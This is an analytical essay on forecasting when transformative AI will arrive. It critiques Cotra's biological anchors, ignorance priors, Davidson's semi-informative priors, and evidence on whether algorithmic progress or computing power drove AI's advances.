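The choice of cases may also make the gap look smaller than it is. Christiano says that an artificial organ a hundred times less efficient than the natural one would often be useless as an implant, so nobody invests in making one and there is nothing to compare. He left out most of the liver's functions because scientists don't understand them well enough to say what a replacement would have to do. He worries that the same will tend to be true of the hardest things biology does, which surely include thinking.

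According to *Biological Anchors*, Cotra combined these comparisons with a second kind, in which she matched AI systems with animals of similar computing power, and settled on a factor of ten rather than simply taking the average. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* reports that her efficiency adjustments ranged from about 10 to 1,000, depending on the anchor. She seems to have applied the largest to the lifetime anchor. According to Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, she thought that anchor's unadjusted figure was too low partly because other technologies compare poorly with nature.

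A factor of ten is at the bottom of Christiano's range for chips and below his typical gap. The simplified calculation for a medium-horizon training run gives 2040 with a tenfold penalty, about 2046 with a hundredfold penalty, and about 2060 with a thousandfold penalty.

### Inventions that did not wait

Christiano's notes on history also provide a rough check on whether flight is typical. Dialysis became reasonably economical in the 1960s, although the machines still use hundreds of times as much power as a kidney. Solar panels became practical in the same decade, when they cost about a hundred times what they do now. Even today's panels take about 10,000 times as long as the fastest-growing water plants to collect as much energy as went into making them. Film cameras were useful for more than a century, although they had perhaps a thousandth of the eye's resolution.

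Dialysis machines still use more power than a kidney, and solar panels still take longer than plants to repay the energy used to make them. A forecaster who assumed that these machines would become useful only after matching nature on those measures would have predicted too late a date. The result also depends on the measure chosen, since solar panels already capture a larger share of sunlight than plants do. People found uses for machines that were far worse than the natural version in other ways because they could run them on mains electricity, or because a poor substitute for a kidney is much better than none. These cases fit Karnofsky's view that a biological figure is more useful for bounding a date than for predicting it.

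Matching nature was not enough in at least one case. Engines have been better than bird muscle for more than a century, yet nobody has built a practical passenger aircraft that flaps its wings. Kokotajlo himself found that a full aerodynamic theory of flapping flight is still an open problem. Shorty's forecast came true because it covered flying machines of any kind, and fixed wings turned out to be much easier to build. Likewise, a forecast that some route will lead to transformative AI is safer than a forecast that brain-sized networks trained by a particular method will.

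AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) outlines a study that still has no results. It lists 32 problems with both evolved and engineered solutions, including jumping, producing light, adhesiveness and toxicity. For each problem, the researchers planned to find out how long engineers took to get from half of nature's best performance to matching it, and then to doubling it, and whether progress changed speed around the point where they matched it. They also wanted to know how efficient the first machines to match nature's performance were, how much longer engineers took to match its efficiency, and how closely the successful designs resembled nature's. The more similar the answers were across problems, the more confidently the researchers would have applied them to AI.

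### Whether the gap is constant

Cotra's use of the comparisons assumes that the gap between natural and engineered designs is about the same in different fields at any given time. The commenter who defended her report in December 2025, under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, called this "kind of a crazy argument in some absolute sense". The commenter considered the method a bad way to forecast AI, but better than the others people had tried. The commenter's reason for thinking biology could tell us anything about machines built on different principles was that people had tried the reasoning in a few cases where they knew the result, and it "kinda sorta works".

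The same commenter said that trusting the rule would require fixed measures, better estimates, more cases, evidence that the gap was also similar across fields in earlier decades, and a theory that explains it. The existing data allow crude versions of some of these checks.

The result of comparing evolved and engineered flight depends heavily on the choice of measure. AI Impacts' figures put evolution hundreds of times ahead, level, or fifty times behind, depending on whether the score includes mass and whether sunlight counts. The commenter's proposed theory narrows the options, since it applies only to qualities that both evolution and engineers optimized for. Travelling far on little energy, for instance, matters much more to a migrating butterfly than to the designers of a fighter aircraft. But someone would have to decide which measures qualify before looking at the scores.

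The idea that the gap between evolved and engineered designs is similar across fields fits earlier decades less well. For the gap to stay similar, engineers must progress at a similar speed in every field. Between the Wright Flyer and the 747-400, which first flew in 1988, aircraft improved about fifteenfold on the score for mass times distance. Christiano estimates that chips' operations per watt rose about tenfold every five years from 2000. Cameras hardly improved on his overall measure between 2003 and 2008.

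In 2000, the best airliner was within a factor of four of the albatross's efficiency, while a cheap desktop processor was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the brain. By 2017, when Nvidia released the V100, the computing gap had shrunk to a factor of 10 to 100, and the airliner gap had hardly changed. The two fields' gaps were clearly different in 2000, but a researcher who compared them in 2017 might have thought that the gap was constant across fields. More efficient machines than the cheap processor existed in 2000, but choosing one would be unlikely to close a gap of three or four orders of magnitude.

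This compares two fields, each on a measure chosen for convenience, so it doesn't refute the rule. But it suggests that the consistency Christiano noticed may have depended partly on when he looked. It also makes the penalty's size harder to defend, because the comparisons with kidneys and solar panels would then be weak evidence of how far AI algorithms were behind the brain in 2020.

Another participant in the 2025 discussion thought that a weak argument should hardly change anyone's mind, even if it is the best available, because people can produce weak arguments for any date. The defender replied that somebody who starts with almost no idea can reasonably learn a lot from the first argument with any connection to reality, and gave the framework as a whole a "medium" probability of being a good way to think about the subject. Both accepted that it is usually a mistake to change one's mind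 a lot because of an argument whose only merit is being the most detailed.

### The Moon and the spaceship

Alexander's Victorian scientist uses the method at its worst, predicting when space travel will arrive by asking when ships will be as large as the Moon. The reasoning follows the same steps as Shorty's. The Moon travels through space and ships are growing steadily towards its size, just as birds travel through the air and engines were improving towards bird muscle. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander says the mistake is tying progress to size, which is easy to measure, when it depended on fundamental advances such as working out how rockets work.

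The need for rockets doesn't by itself separate the two cases, though, since aircraft also needed fundamental advances. One difference is that the Moon's size has nothing to do with why it stays in space. A pebble in the same orbit would stay there too, and the Victorian could have known this from Newton. Power, however, appears in the equation for level flight, and a bird with much weaker muscles could not take off.

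Another difference is that better engines produced partial successes before piloted powered flight. In 1896 Langley flew an unpiloted, steam-powered model for about a kilometre, which nobody could have done with the engines of 1800. Ships, by contrast, grew enormously between the first canoes and the *Great Eastern* of 1858 without bringing space travel any closer.

By the second standard, computation looks much more like engine power than like the size of ships, because AI systems have improved a great deal as developers used more of it to train them. By the first standard, it falls somewhere in between. The amount of computation is clearly related to intelligence, since a brain with most of its neurons removed would not work as well, while Yudkowsky's 20 watts is related only indirectly. But nobody has an equation for how much computation a mind needs.

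That matters because the pioneers of flight didn't have to rely on birds. Before the Wrights built their engine, they used their own measurements of wings and propellers to calculate that they would need about eight horsepower. If the calculation had disagreed with a comparison to bird muscle, they could have trusted the calculation. Forecasters of AI have no such calculation to compare with an estimate based on the brain, so they can't tell in advance whether they are in Shorty's position or the Victorian's.

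## Whether a range of twenty orders of magnitude says more than ignorance

Forecasters have no equation for how much computation a mind needs, so they have to work with a range. The figures usually quoted for Cotra's biological anchors run from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP, a factor of 10^17. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander imagines an optimist who is reassured that none of the figures is 5 FLOP or 10^9999 FLOP, and a pessimist who replies that such a wide range hardly constrains anyone's expectations.

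Seventeen orders of magnitude understates the uncertainty, because each anchor is itself uncertain. The lifetime anchor falls to 10^22 FLOP with Carlsmith's low figure for the brain, and the evolution anchor rises to 10^45 if it counts all the information processing that sunlight could have powered, which widens the range to 23 orders. A single neural-network anchor can also span a wide range. Cotra thought a network might perform anywhere from 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per second for each parameter, so a model running at 10^16 FLOP/s could have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She also considered every horizon from one second to several years plausible. In her formula, those two uncertainties alone change the training compute by about eleven orders of magnitude.

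A range this wide can still contain information. How much depends on what a forecaster would have believed without it.

### Ignorance has no natural scale

An ignorance prior is a probability distribution meant to express no knowledge beyond the question itself. Suppose a forecaster knows only that human-level AI needs more than 10^23 FLOP, slightly less than GPT-3 used, and less than 10^60, the estimate for simulating every atom in living things and their surroundings. If the forecaster treats all the possibilities alike, the resulting distribution depends on the units.

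If a forecaster treats every amount of FLOP up to 10^60 as equally likely, there is a 90% chance that the requirement is above 10^59, because 90% of those amounts are. If the forecaster instead treats every efficiency (one divided by the FLOP required) as equally likely, there is a 90% chance that the requirement is below 10^24. A log-uniform prior, which gives each order of magnitude the same probability, falls between these extremes.

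The forecaster could also treat every arrival year as equally likely. This is the same as the log-uniform prior if computation grows at a constant rate, but not if growth slows. In the table, computation starts at 10^23 FLOP and grows tenfold every two years for twenty years, then tenfold every ten years, so it takes 290 years to reach 10^60 FLOP.

| What the prior treats as equally likely | Chance that 10^33 FLOP is enough | Chance that 10^41 FLOP is enough |
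|---|---|---|
| Every amount of FLOP | 10^-27 | 10^-19 |
| Every arrival year | 7% | 34% |
| Every order of magnitude | 27% | 49% |
| Every efficiency | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Most people would choose the log-uniform prior, since someone who doesn't know even the rough size of a number has no reason to favour one order of magnitude over another. That choice seems sensible, but it is a judgment about the problem. The forecaster also has to choose where the distribution starts and stops, because without limits its probabilities can't add up to 100%.

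### Counting the bits

One bit of information is enough to halve a range of equally likely possibilities. The log-uniform prior above covers 37 orders of magnitude and the anchors cover 17, so the anchors add

log2(37 ÷ 17) ≈ 1.1 bits

That is slightly more than the answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question, which seems a poor return on 169 pages.

But the result depends on the prior's upper limit. If the forecaster had already ruled out everything above 10^45, the anchors would add only 0.4 bits. The same anchors would add 2.2 bits with an upper limit of 10^100, and 9.2 bits with Alexander's joke figure of 10^9999. The optimist and the pessimist can therefore both calculate correctly and still disagree about how much the anchors add, because they started with different ideas of what was possible.

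Cotra's actual forecast is also not a flat range. She left 10% for requirements above the evolution anchor and favoured the middle of the scale. The general formula is

gain in bits = sum of p × log2(p ÷ q)

Here p is the new forecast's probability for each part of the scale, and q is the prior's. If 90% is spread evenly from 10^24 to 10^41 and 10% from there to 10^60, the gain over the original prior falls from 1.1 bits to 0.6. Cotra's weights are closer to 75% on the eight orders of magnitude between 10^29 and 10^37 and 15% on the rest of the anchors' range, which brings the gain back to about 1.0 bits.

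A forecaster who says the requirement lies between 10^24 and 10^41 claims 1.1 bits of information, but so would someone who picked a range of seventeen orders of magnitude at random. Under the log-uniform prior, a range of that width has a 46% chance of containing the answer. Yudkowsky makes this point in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, where his character Humbali suggests that Moravec had at least shown that human-level AI was unlikely with supercomputers running at 10^7 operations per second and likely by 10^19. Yudkowsky replies that a range so wide could easily include the answer by coincidence. If the requirement turns out to lie between 10^24 and 10^41, that will be only weak evidence that biology was a good guide to it.

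### From orders of magnitude to years

The range looks much less absurd in years, because effective compute grows exponentially. The time it takes to cross a range is

years = orders of magnitude ÷ log10(growth per year)

According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's forecast implied growth of about 3.6-fold a year, while later measurements gave 10.7-fold. Crossing seventeen orders of magnitude takes about 31 years at the first rate and about 17 at the second. The table starts from the 3 × 10^23 FLOP that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020 and assumes growth never slows.

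| Requirement (FLOP) | Years after 2020, at 3.6-fold a year | Years after 2020, at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1 | 1 |
| 10^30 | 12 | 6 |
| 10^33 | 17 | 9 |
| 10^36 | 23 | 12 |
| 10^41 | 31 | 17 |
| 10^60 | 66 | 35 |

A forecast that AI will arrive within a particular period of about thirty years is useful to a government or a foundation, even if nobody can say much about how many FLOP it will need.

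Most of this precision comes from the trend in computing, as the last row shows. Someone who used no biology, and assumed only that growth would continue and that 10^60 FLOP would be enough, could already predict human-level AI within 66 years. The anchors roughly halve the range of dates, as they do the range of FLOP, so they still add about one bit.

That trend includes growth in spending, which can't outpace the economy forever. Suppose effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year for fifteen years and only 1.3-fold a year after that. The first fifteen years cover about 8.3 orders of magnitude and the remaining 8.7 take another 76 years, so crossing all seventeen takes 91 years instead of 31.

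Slower growth also makes it matter more if the compute requirement lies outside the range. If the requirement is 10^50 FLOP, the extra nine orders of magnitude add 16 years at the original growth rate and 79 at the slower one. And if current methods can't produce human-level AI at any scale, which is the first condition in Karnofsky's argument about bounds, increasing compute across the whole range won't produce it either.

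A very wide distribution over computation can still give too narrow a range of dates. According to Alexander, Cotra's forecast, which assumed fixed growth rates, gave less than a 10% chance that human-level AI would arrive by the median date he saw in discussion in 2026.

### A forecast from the calendar

We can test what biology adds by making a forecast without it. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Each year this person learns how much time, labour and computation researchers have spent, and that they still haven't built human-level AI. Davidson asks what the person should believe by 2021.

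The simplest version treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Every failure is evidence that the chance is low. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/N, and n years have failed, the probability of success in the next m years is

m ÷ (N + n + m − 1)

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule of this kind for estimating whether the sun will rise tomorrow. His version treats every possible chance of success as equally likely, which makes N equal to 2. With 64 failures by 2020, it gives a 16/81 chance, or about 20%, of human-level AI by 2036.

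Davidson rejects that answer because Laplace's rule would have given a 50% chance of success in 1956 and 91% within ten years. The rule's results also depend on the choice of units, as those of the priors over FLOP do. If a trial lasts two years instead of one, the chance of success in the first decade is 83%, and if it lasts a month, the chance is 99%.

He therefore chose N by looking at other cases, which is why he calls his priors semi-informative. For instance, he listed eleven major advances in science and technology, and the median time people took to complete them was 75 years. He considered all these comparisons fairly weak, but he used them to put N between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as his central estimate. The probability by 2036 is then about 4%, with a range of 1.5% to 9%.

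He also tried counting a trial as a 1% increase in the total work researchers had done, or in the computation used for the largest AI system. Both have grown quickly, so more trials happen each year, and his central estimates rise to 8% and 15%. Davidson partly calibrated the computation version with the lifetime and evolution anchors, so it still relies on biology. His final forecast mixes all three versions and reserves some probability for human-level AI being impossible.

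The table sets his results beside those of Cotra's model, as *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports them.

| By the end of | Anchors | Davidson's central estimate | Davidson's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 18% | 8% | 1% to 18% |
| 2100 | 80% | 20% | 5% to 35% |

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, remembered her figure for 2036 as roughly 15%, which is closer still to Davidson's. Davidson forecasts AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as any person, while Cotra forecasts transformative AI. This difference in targets is probably too small to explain the gap between their forecasts by 2100.

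A better explanation is that Davidson's framework has no end point. In his model, each failure makes the next trial look less promising, so the forecast rises more and more slowly. He lists as a weakness that the framework can't account for a time by which people will probably have succeeded. Cotra's model includes such a time, the date when people could afford the amount of computation in the evolution anchor. So biology changes the forecast for 2036 modestly and the forecast for 2100 greatly.

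A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* called Davidson's prior "useless", objecting that no clear event counts as the first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson accepts that a constant chance of success is unrealistic. He compared his model with one in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and found that after about fifty years the two agreed to within a factor of about two on the chance of success. This helps answer the objection to a constant chance, but choosing N still requires judgment.

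Another commenter, on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, proposed a different way to reason from ignorance. If the number of people interested in when AI will arrive grows exponentially, half of all the people who ever ask the question will ask it during the last doubling, so a typical asker should expect AI within about one doubling time. Davidson cites a growth rate of 11.4% a year for AI papers, or a doubling every six and a half years. If that is a fair guide to the number of people asking, someone who asked in 2021 should have expected AI by about 2027. Davidson's calendar-year version, with N at 300, has a median more than 360 years away. Neither estimate uses biology, and they differ by more than any two of Cotra's anchors do at 3.6-fold growth.

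### Whether doubt should push a forecast later

Some people, like Humbali in Yudkowsky's dialogue, think a forecaster who expects AI early should move towards Cotra's later date simply because the forecaster might be wrong. An early forecast concentrates its probability in fewer years, so it has lower entropy (it is less spread out). Humbali concludes that doubt should raise the entropy and move the median later.

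Yudkowsky answers by taking the reasoning further. Our species has existed for at least 50,000 years without building human-level AI, so somebody might guess that it will take about as long again. A forecast with a median 50,000 years away has far higher entropy than Cotra's, so by Humbali's standard it should be extremely modest. But it implies a roughly 99% chance that AI won't arrive in the next thousand years, and even Humbali admits that saying so would sound overconfident.

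The example is close to Laplace's rule with the first trial set at the origin of the species. After 50,000 yearly failures, the rule gives a 2% chance of success in the next thousand years. Davidson avoids this result by starting in 1956 or by giving earlier years much less weight, since almost nobody was trying to build AI then.

Humbali's arithmetic is correct, but only if he measures entropy over the waiting time in years. If AI has the same chance of arriving every year, doubling the median adds one bit of entropy, so a median of 50,000 years has nearly eleven bits more than a median of thirty and counts as more "modest". The two forecasts have the same entropy if he measures it over the logarithm of the waiting time instead.

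Humbali then says that a median of thirty years expresses about as much uncertainty as anyone can have, since a later median means that AI probably won't arrive within thirty years and an earlier one means that it probably will. But the same argument works for ten years or three hundred, and his median looks neutral only because he chose to ask about thirty.

Doubt about a model should instead move a forecaster towards whatever they would believe without it:

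revised probability = (1 − d) × model's probability + d × fallback probability

Doubt about a model can raise or lower a forecast, depending on what the forecaster would believe without the model. Suppose the model gives a 70% chance of AI by 2060, and d, the chance that the model is worthless, is 20%. If the forecaster would otherwise give even odds, the revised figure is 66%. If they would otherwise accept Davidson's forecast, which Karnofsky read as 13% by 2060, it is about 59%. If they would otherwise trust the argument from doublings and say 95%, it is 75%.

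Yudkowsky says he shifts his own dates a little later because events have tended to take longer than he guessed. That is a specific reason to expect later dates, but it doesn't single out 2050. His argument is convincing, but it doesn't support an early date either. Alexander applies the same point to people who conclude from a forecast's flaws that nothing unusual will happen. He calls this inference the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, since a flawed forecast can also be too late.

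### The best of a bad lot

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky acknowledged that the anchors method was less reliable because it depended on many assumptions and uncertain estimates, but he still found it the most informative forecast of transformative AI. People who fund research have to act on some view of when AI will arrive, even if they refuse to forecast it. If every method is poor, it seems reasonable to use the best one available.

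Yudkowsky thinks Cotra's uncertainty should have led her to discard the model and start again. He accepts that anyone who makes plans acts as if some dates were more likely than others. But he thinks forecasters should admit that these probabilities are intuitive, expect them to be bad, and adopt a general policy that works with two years' warning or less. He also worries that the many caveats and alternative calculations in a long report will give it authority.

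How much a method's answer should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely the method is to give that answer when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will arrive between 2040 and 2060, and then reads a calculation that gives 2050. If the calculation was twice as likely to give that answer when it is right as when it is wrong, the chance rises to 33%. If it would have given 2050 whatever the truth, as Platt's law suggests, the chance stays at 20%, even if no better method exists.

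So "best of a bad lot" can justify a small change of mind, but not adopting Cotra's distribution outright. Alexander reached much the same view. He wrote in 2022 that his update from the report was not "literally zero", mainly because of Christiano's comparisons with nature and Shulman's case for hardware. He didn't care exactly how large the update was, because the report roughly matched the average of what he already believed. In his 2026 review, he recommends treating such forecasts as small updates from near-total uncertainty to partial uncertainty.

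Yudkowsky's advice makes most sense for readers who can't stop a precise-looking number from influencing them. But someone who discards the anchors still has to base their plans on something, and an unstated intuition is harder to check than a bad model and not necessarily better.

### Scoring the anchors against the prior

A scoring rule can compare forecasts once people know the result. Under the logarithmic rule, each forecaster scores log2 of the probability they gave to what happened, so they do best on average by stating what they believe. The gap between two scores is the same whether the forecasters work in FLOP, orders of magnitude or years, because a change of units affects both forecasts equally. This avoids the problem with entropy, but someone still has to choose a prior to compare with the anchors.

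The table uses Davidson's central estimate as that prior.

| Human-level AI arrives | Anchors | Davidson | Anchors' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2036 | 18% | 8% | 1.2 bits |
| 2037 to 2100 | 62% | 12% | 2.4 bits |
| After 2100, or never | 20% | 80% | −2.0 bits |

The anchors will score better than the other forecast if human-level AI arrives at any time this century. But it will arrive only once, and a single event is weak evidence for one forecast over the other. Someone who thought the two equally credible, and then saw AI arrive by 2036, should assign a probability of about 69% to the anchors being the better forecast. In that case, a forecaster who had ignored biology and given AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2036 would have scored better than both.

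A fairer test of the biology would estimate how much effective compute the first human-level AI took to train, and score the forecasts against that. The version of the anchors that puts 90% between 10^24 and 10^41 and 10% above would score 1.0 bits better than the log-uniform prior from 10^23 to 10^60 if the requirement is inside the anchors' range, and 2.4 bits worse if it is above. The anchors therefore have the better expected score only if the requirement has more than about a 71% chance of being inside their range. They are the better choice for somebody as confident in the range as Cotra, but not for somebody who gives it a 60% chance.

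No scoring rule can fully score Yudkowsky's forecast, because he declines to state a distribution. He concedes that his behaviour seems to imply a median well before 2050. If so, he gave AI more than Cotra's 50% chance of arriving by 2050, and he would outscore her on that question if it does, though nobody could say by how much.

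## Whether AI has advanced through computing power or through ideas

Yudkowsky makes two testable claims about the past, though he gives no distribution over future dates. Both concern Cotra's assumption that algorithmic progress halves the computation requirement every two to three years. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky extends that rate into the past and finds the results absurd.

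His first challenge is about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 is a Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all large language models have used since. At Cotra's rate, the computation needed for a given result halves in about two years, so a network built only from methods older than the Transformer should match GPT-2 with about twice the computation. The second challenge is about Go. AlphaGo first beat a professional in 2015, three or four halvings after 2006, so the methods of 2006 should reach professional level with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computation. By the same reasoning, methods older than deep learning should have been able to reproduce any result of 2021 with about fifty times the computation.

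If Yudkowsky is right that this is absurd, some of the progress came from inventions that a little more computing power could not have replaced.

### How researchers measure better algorithms

The usual measure compares an old method with a new one at the same level of performance:

gain = computation the old method needs ÷ computation the new method needs

Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured this directly for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They found a 44-fold gain between 2012 and 2019, which is the source of Cotra's sixteen-month halving time. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) studied language models by fitting a statistical model to the published results of hundreds of systems instead of retraining them. They estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or roughly threefold a year. After they updated the data, their 95% interval ran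 from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. Parker Whitfill argued that the method could overstate progress by about a factor of ten, because the developers with the most computing power may also have had the best algorithms.

Epoch AI collected the later estimates and found that they varied even more. One of its researchers, who had worked on several of them, guessed that the gain was about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it was between twofold and fiftyfold. He said his guess might change from day to day.

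All these estimates express the gain as a single number, which makes sense only if the gain is the same for small and large models. To see when it would be, suppose a model's error falls with computation C according to

error = a × C^(−α)

Error means how badly the model predicts the next word, beyond the minimum that no model can avoid. If a new method lowers a without changing α, the old method needs the same multiple of the new method's computation to match its error at every scale. If the new method raises α, that multiple grows with scale. For example, if α is 0.08 for the old method and 0.10 for the new one, each tenfold increase in the new method's computation raises the multiple by a factor of about 1.8, and six tenfold increases raise it by a factor of 32. If the new method's α were 0.105, six tenfold increases would raise it by a factor of 75. It would be hard to tell an α of 0.10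 from one of 0.105 in a small experiment.

### A few inventions that help more at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual inventions behind Ho's factor of 22,000. They trained small Transformers and changed one component at a time, such as the optimizer or the way the network keeps track of word order. Most changes reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings, including the switch to the Transformer itself, predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain, because some of them solved the same problems. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces and mixture-of-experts brought the total to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

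They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the standard network for text before 2017, at different scales. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Its performance improved faster than the LSTM's as computation increased, and this rate hardly changed when they removed the improvements made to Transformers after 2017.

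The other invention whose value grew with scale was a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training text. OpenAI researchers had published a rule in 2020 that used too little text for large models, and DeepMind researchers corrected it in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and estimated these gains:

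| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 |
| Total | About 3,360 |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes make up 88% of the total. So most of what looked like steady progress may have come from two inventions that became more valuable each year as developers bought more chips.

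At 10^16 FLOP, the estimated gain over the same period is only a factor of about 20. Suppose a laboratory starts with old methods and little computing power and ends with new methods and a lot of computing power. If it changes its methods first, the new ideas appear to give a gain of 20. If it adds the computing power first, the same ideas appear to give a gain of 3,360. The difference, a factor of about 170, arises only when the laboratory has both, so dividing the credit between ideas and computing power is to some extent arbitrary.

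The choice of old method also affects the measured rate of progress. Mixture-of-experts is about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at any scale. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models seems to improve in efficiency by 63% a year when compared with the LSTM, but shows no improvement after the initial factor of two when compared with the ordinary Transformer. A forecaster who extrapolated the 63% would be predicting new ideas from a trend that required only larger models.

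These results rest on a long extrapolation. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, and the estimate for 2023 extends the curve about five orders of magnitude further, so small errors in the slope would change the estimate a lot. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models across many tests, reports that there was too little data to check whether progress depends on scale. But the other evidence also indicates that small experiments show much less progress than Ho's estimate.

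In a newer test, Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, 2026) took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different combinations of the two. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because success at predicting text can't be compared fairly across different texts. At 10^19 FLOP, the 2025 text was worth a factor of 12 over the 2019 text, and the 2025 recipe was worth a factor of 3.7 over the 2019 recipe.

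| Study | What it covers | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 44 | 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 22,000 | 2.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10^16 FLOP | Language models, 2012–2023 | 20 | 1.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Language models, 2012–2023 | 3,360 | 2.1 |
| Patel and Han, at 10^19 FLOP | Language models and their data, 2019–2025 | 15 | 1.6 |

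Patel and Han's total of 15 is the gain they measured from changing both the recipe and the text. It is lower than the 44 they would have got by multiplying the separate gains from each change. They still found the two kinds of improvement mostly independent, because the sum of one effect for the recipe and one for the text explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores.

Better training text is hard to credit to either computing power or ideas, because choosing it takes some insight but mostly labour, experiments and a program that can sort through the whole internet. Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. They think its main value was to make larger amounts of computation usable, since big training runs tend to fail in ways that small ones don't. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP can't measure that benefit.

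*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) comes closest to crediting hardware for AI's progress. It attributes advances among the leading models mainly to training computation, which grew almost 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry added a factor of 7.5. But it also finds that some developers needed up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same capability, so private know-how or luck can matter more than several years of shared progress.

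### GPT-2 and Go

Yudkowsky seems to be right about GPT-2. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at the computing budgets of 2017, an LSTM needed about 77 times as much computation as a Transformer. Ho's model gives a factor of 60, and another group estimated 20 to 50 at around 10^19 FLOP. GPT-2 probably took about 10^21 FLOP, and the gap should be larger at that scale. Even a threefold gain every year, much faster than Cotra assumed, would have amounted to only a factor of nine over those two years.

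These experiments used a plain LSTM, while the challenge allows any method known before the Transformer, including convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together. A more elaborate design might get better results. But to reduce the factor from 77 to 2, the best older design would have to be almost forty times as efficient as the LSTM tested.

The size of the gap is less helpful to Yudkowsky's larger argument. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 77 in less than three years and by a factor of 352 in less than four. If LSTMs had kept improving along the measured curve, the most important invention in recent AI would have been worth about three or four years of growth in hardware and spending.

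That estimate may overrate the LSTM, though. An LSTM reads words one after another, so its developers can't divide the work among thousands of chips as easily as they can with a Transformer. The Google researchers designed the Transformer partly to avoid this problem. A FLOP count doesn't reflect this difference, which was one of the main reasons people switched.

Nobody appears to have tried the Go experiment. The nearest evidence is a 2013 review by Katja Grace, which Hernandez and Brown summarize. Across chess, Go and several other fields, she found that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, usually through small steps that made progress fairly smooth. She warned that the figures were probably optimistic, because people pay more attention to problems they are making progress on.

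Two years later AlphaGo rose well above that curve. DeepMind rated it about 1,000 points above the best earlier programs, on a scale where a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games out of eleven. Those programs relied on a kind of random search that researchers introduced in 2006 and had improved since then. Even if every doubling of computation added 100 points, sixteen times as much computation would add only 400 points, and a program from 2006 would have started even further behind AlphaGo. So Yudkowsky is probably right about Go too, if "2006 methods" means the Go programs of 2006.

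A looser reading makes the answer less clear. Convolutional networks date from the 1980s, and in 2008 Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair trained small ones to imitate expert Go players. A team with the knowledge of 2006 and the chips of 2015 might have thought of training a much larger one. The team might also have failed, since researchers had not yet found reliable ways to train networks with many layers. Yudkowsky would have to specify whether the team may try new combinations of old ideas, because the hardware side thinks computing power matters partly because it lets researchers try them.

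### Reasoning models

The largest change in method since Cotra's report came in 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of steps before it answers. Developers train it by reinforcement learning: they give it problems with checkable answers and reinforce the steps that led to correct answers. The trained model can use more computation on a harder problem, and its accuracy tends to rise by a similar amount each time it writes ten times as much.

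The best evidence that reasoning models were more than a refinement comes from the ARC test, created by the AI researcher François Chollet. It consists of small visual puzzles, each with a different rule that the solver has to work out from a few examples. Scores rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, despite a far larger training effort. A change of method then raised the score to 76%, which OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached at the end of 2024.

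In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander concludes that the same period contained no paradigm shift of the kind he took Yudkowsky to expect. He sees a kink in the trend for the length of tasks AI can complete, but thinks it was too small to matter on a scale of many orders of magnitude. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the early reasoning models' advantage on science and mathematics tests was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training compute. At the 3.6-fold yearly growth in effective compute that Cotra's forecast implied, such an increase would take less than two years.

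A single factor of ten may understate the change if reinforcement learning also made later progress faster, as the kink suggests. The factor is also not very informative about a task like ARC, where the older approach was barely improving.

The history of reinforcement learning on language models doesn't help either side much. The method needed an insight, but the insight was of little use until somebody had paid for a large enough model. Reinforcement learning is decades old, and Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that it began to work on language models because they had become good enough to get some answers right by themselves. A model that never succeeds gives the training process nothing to strengthen. Epoch AI similarly suspects that reasoning training would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

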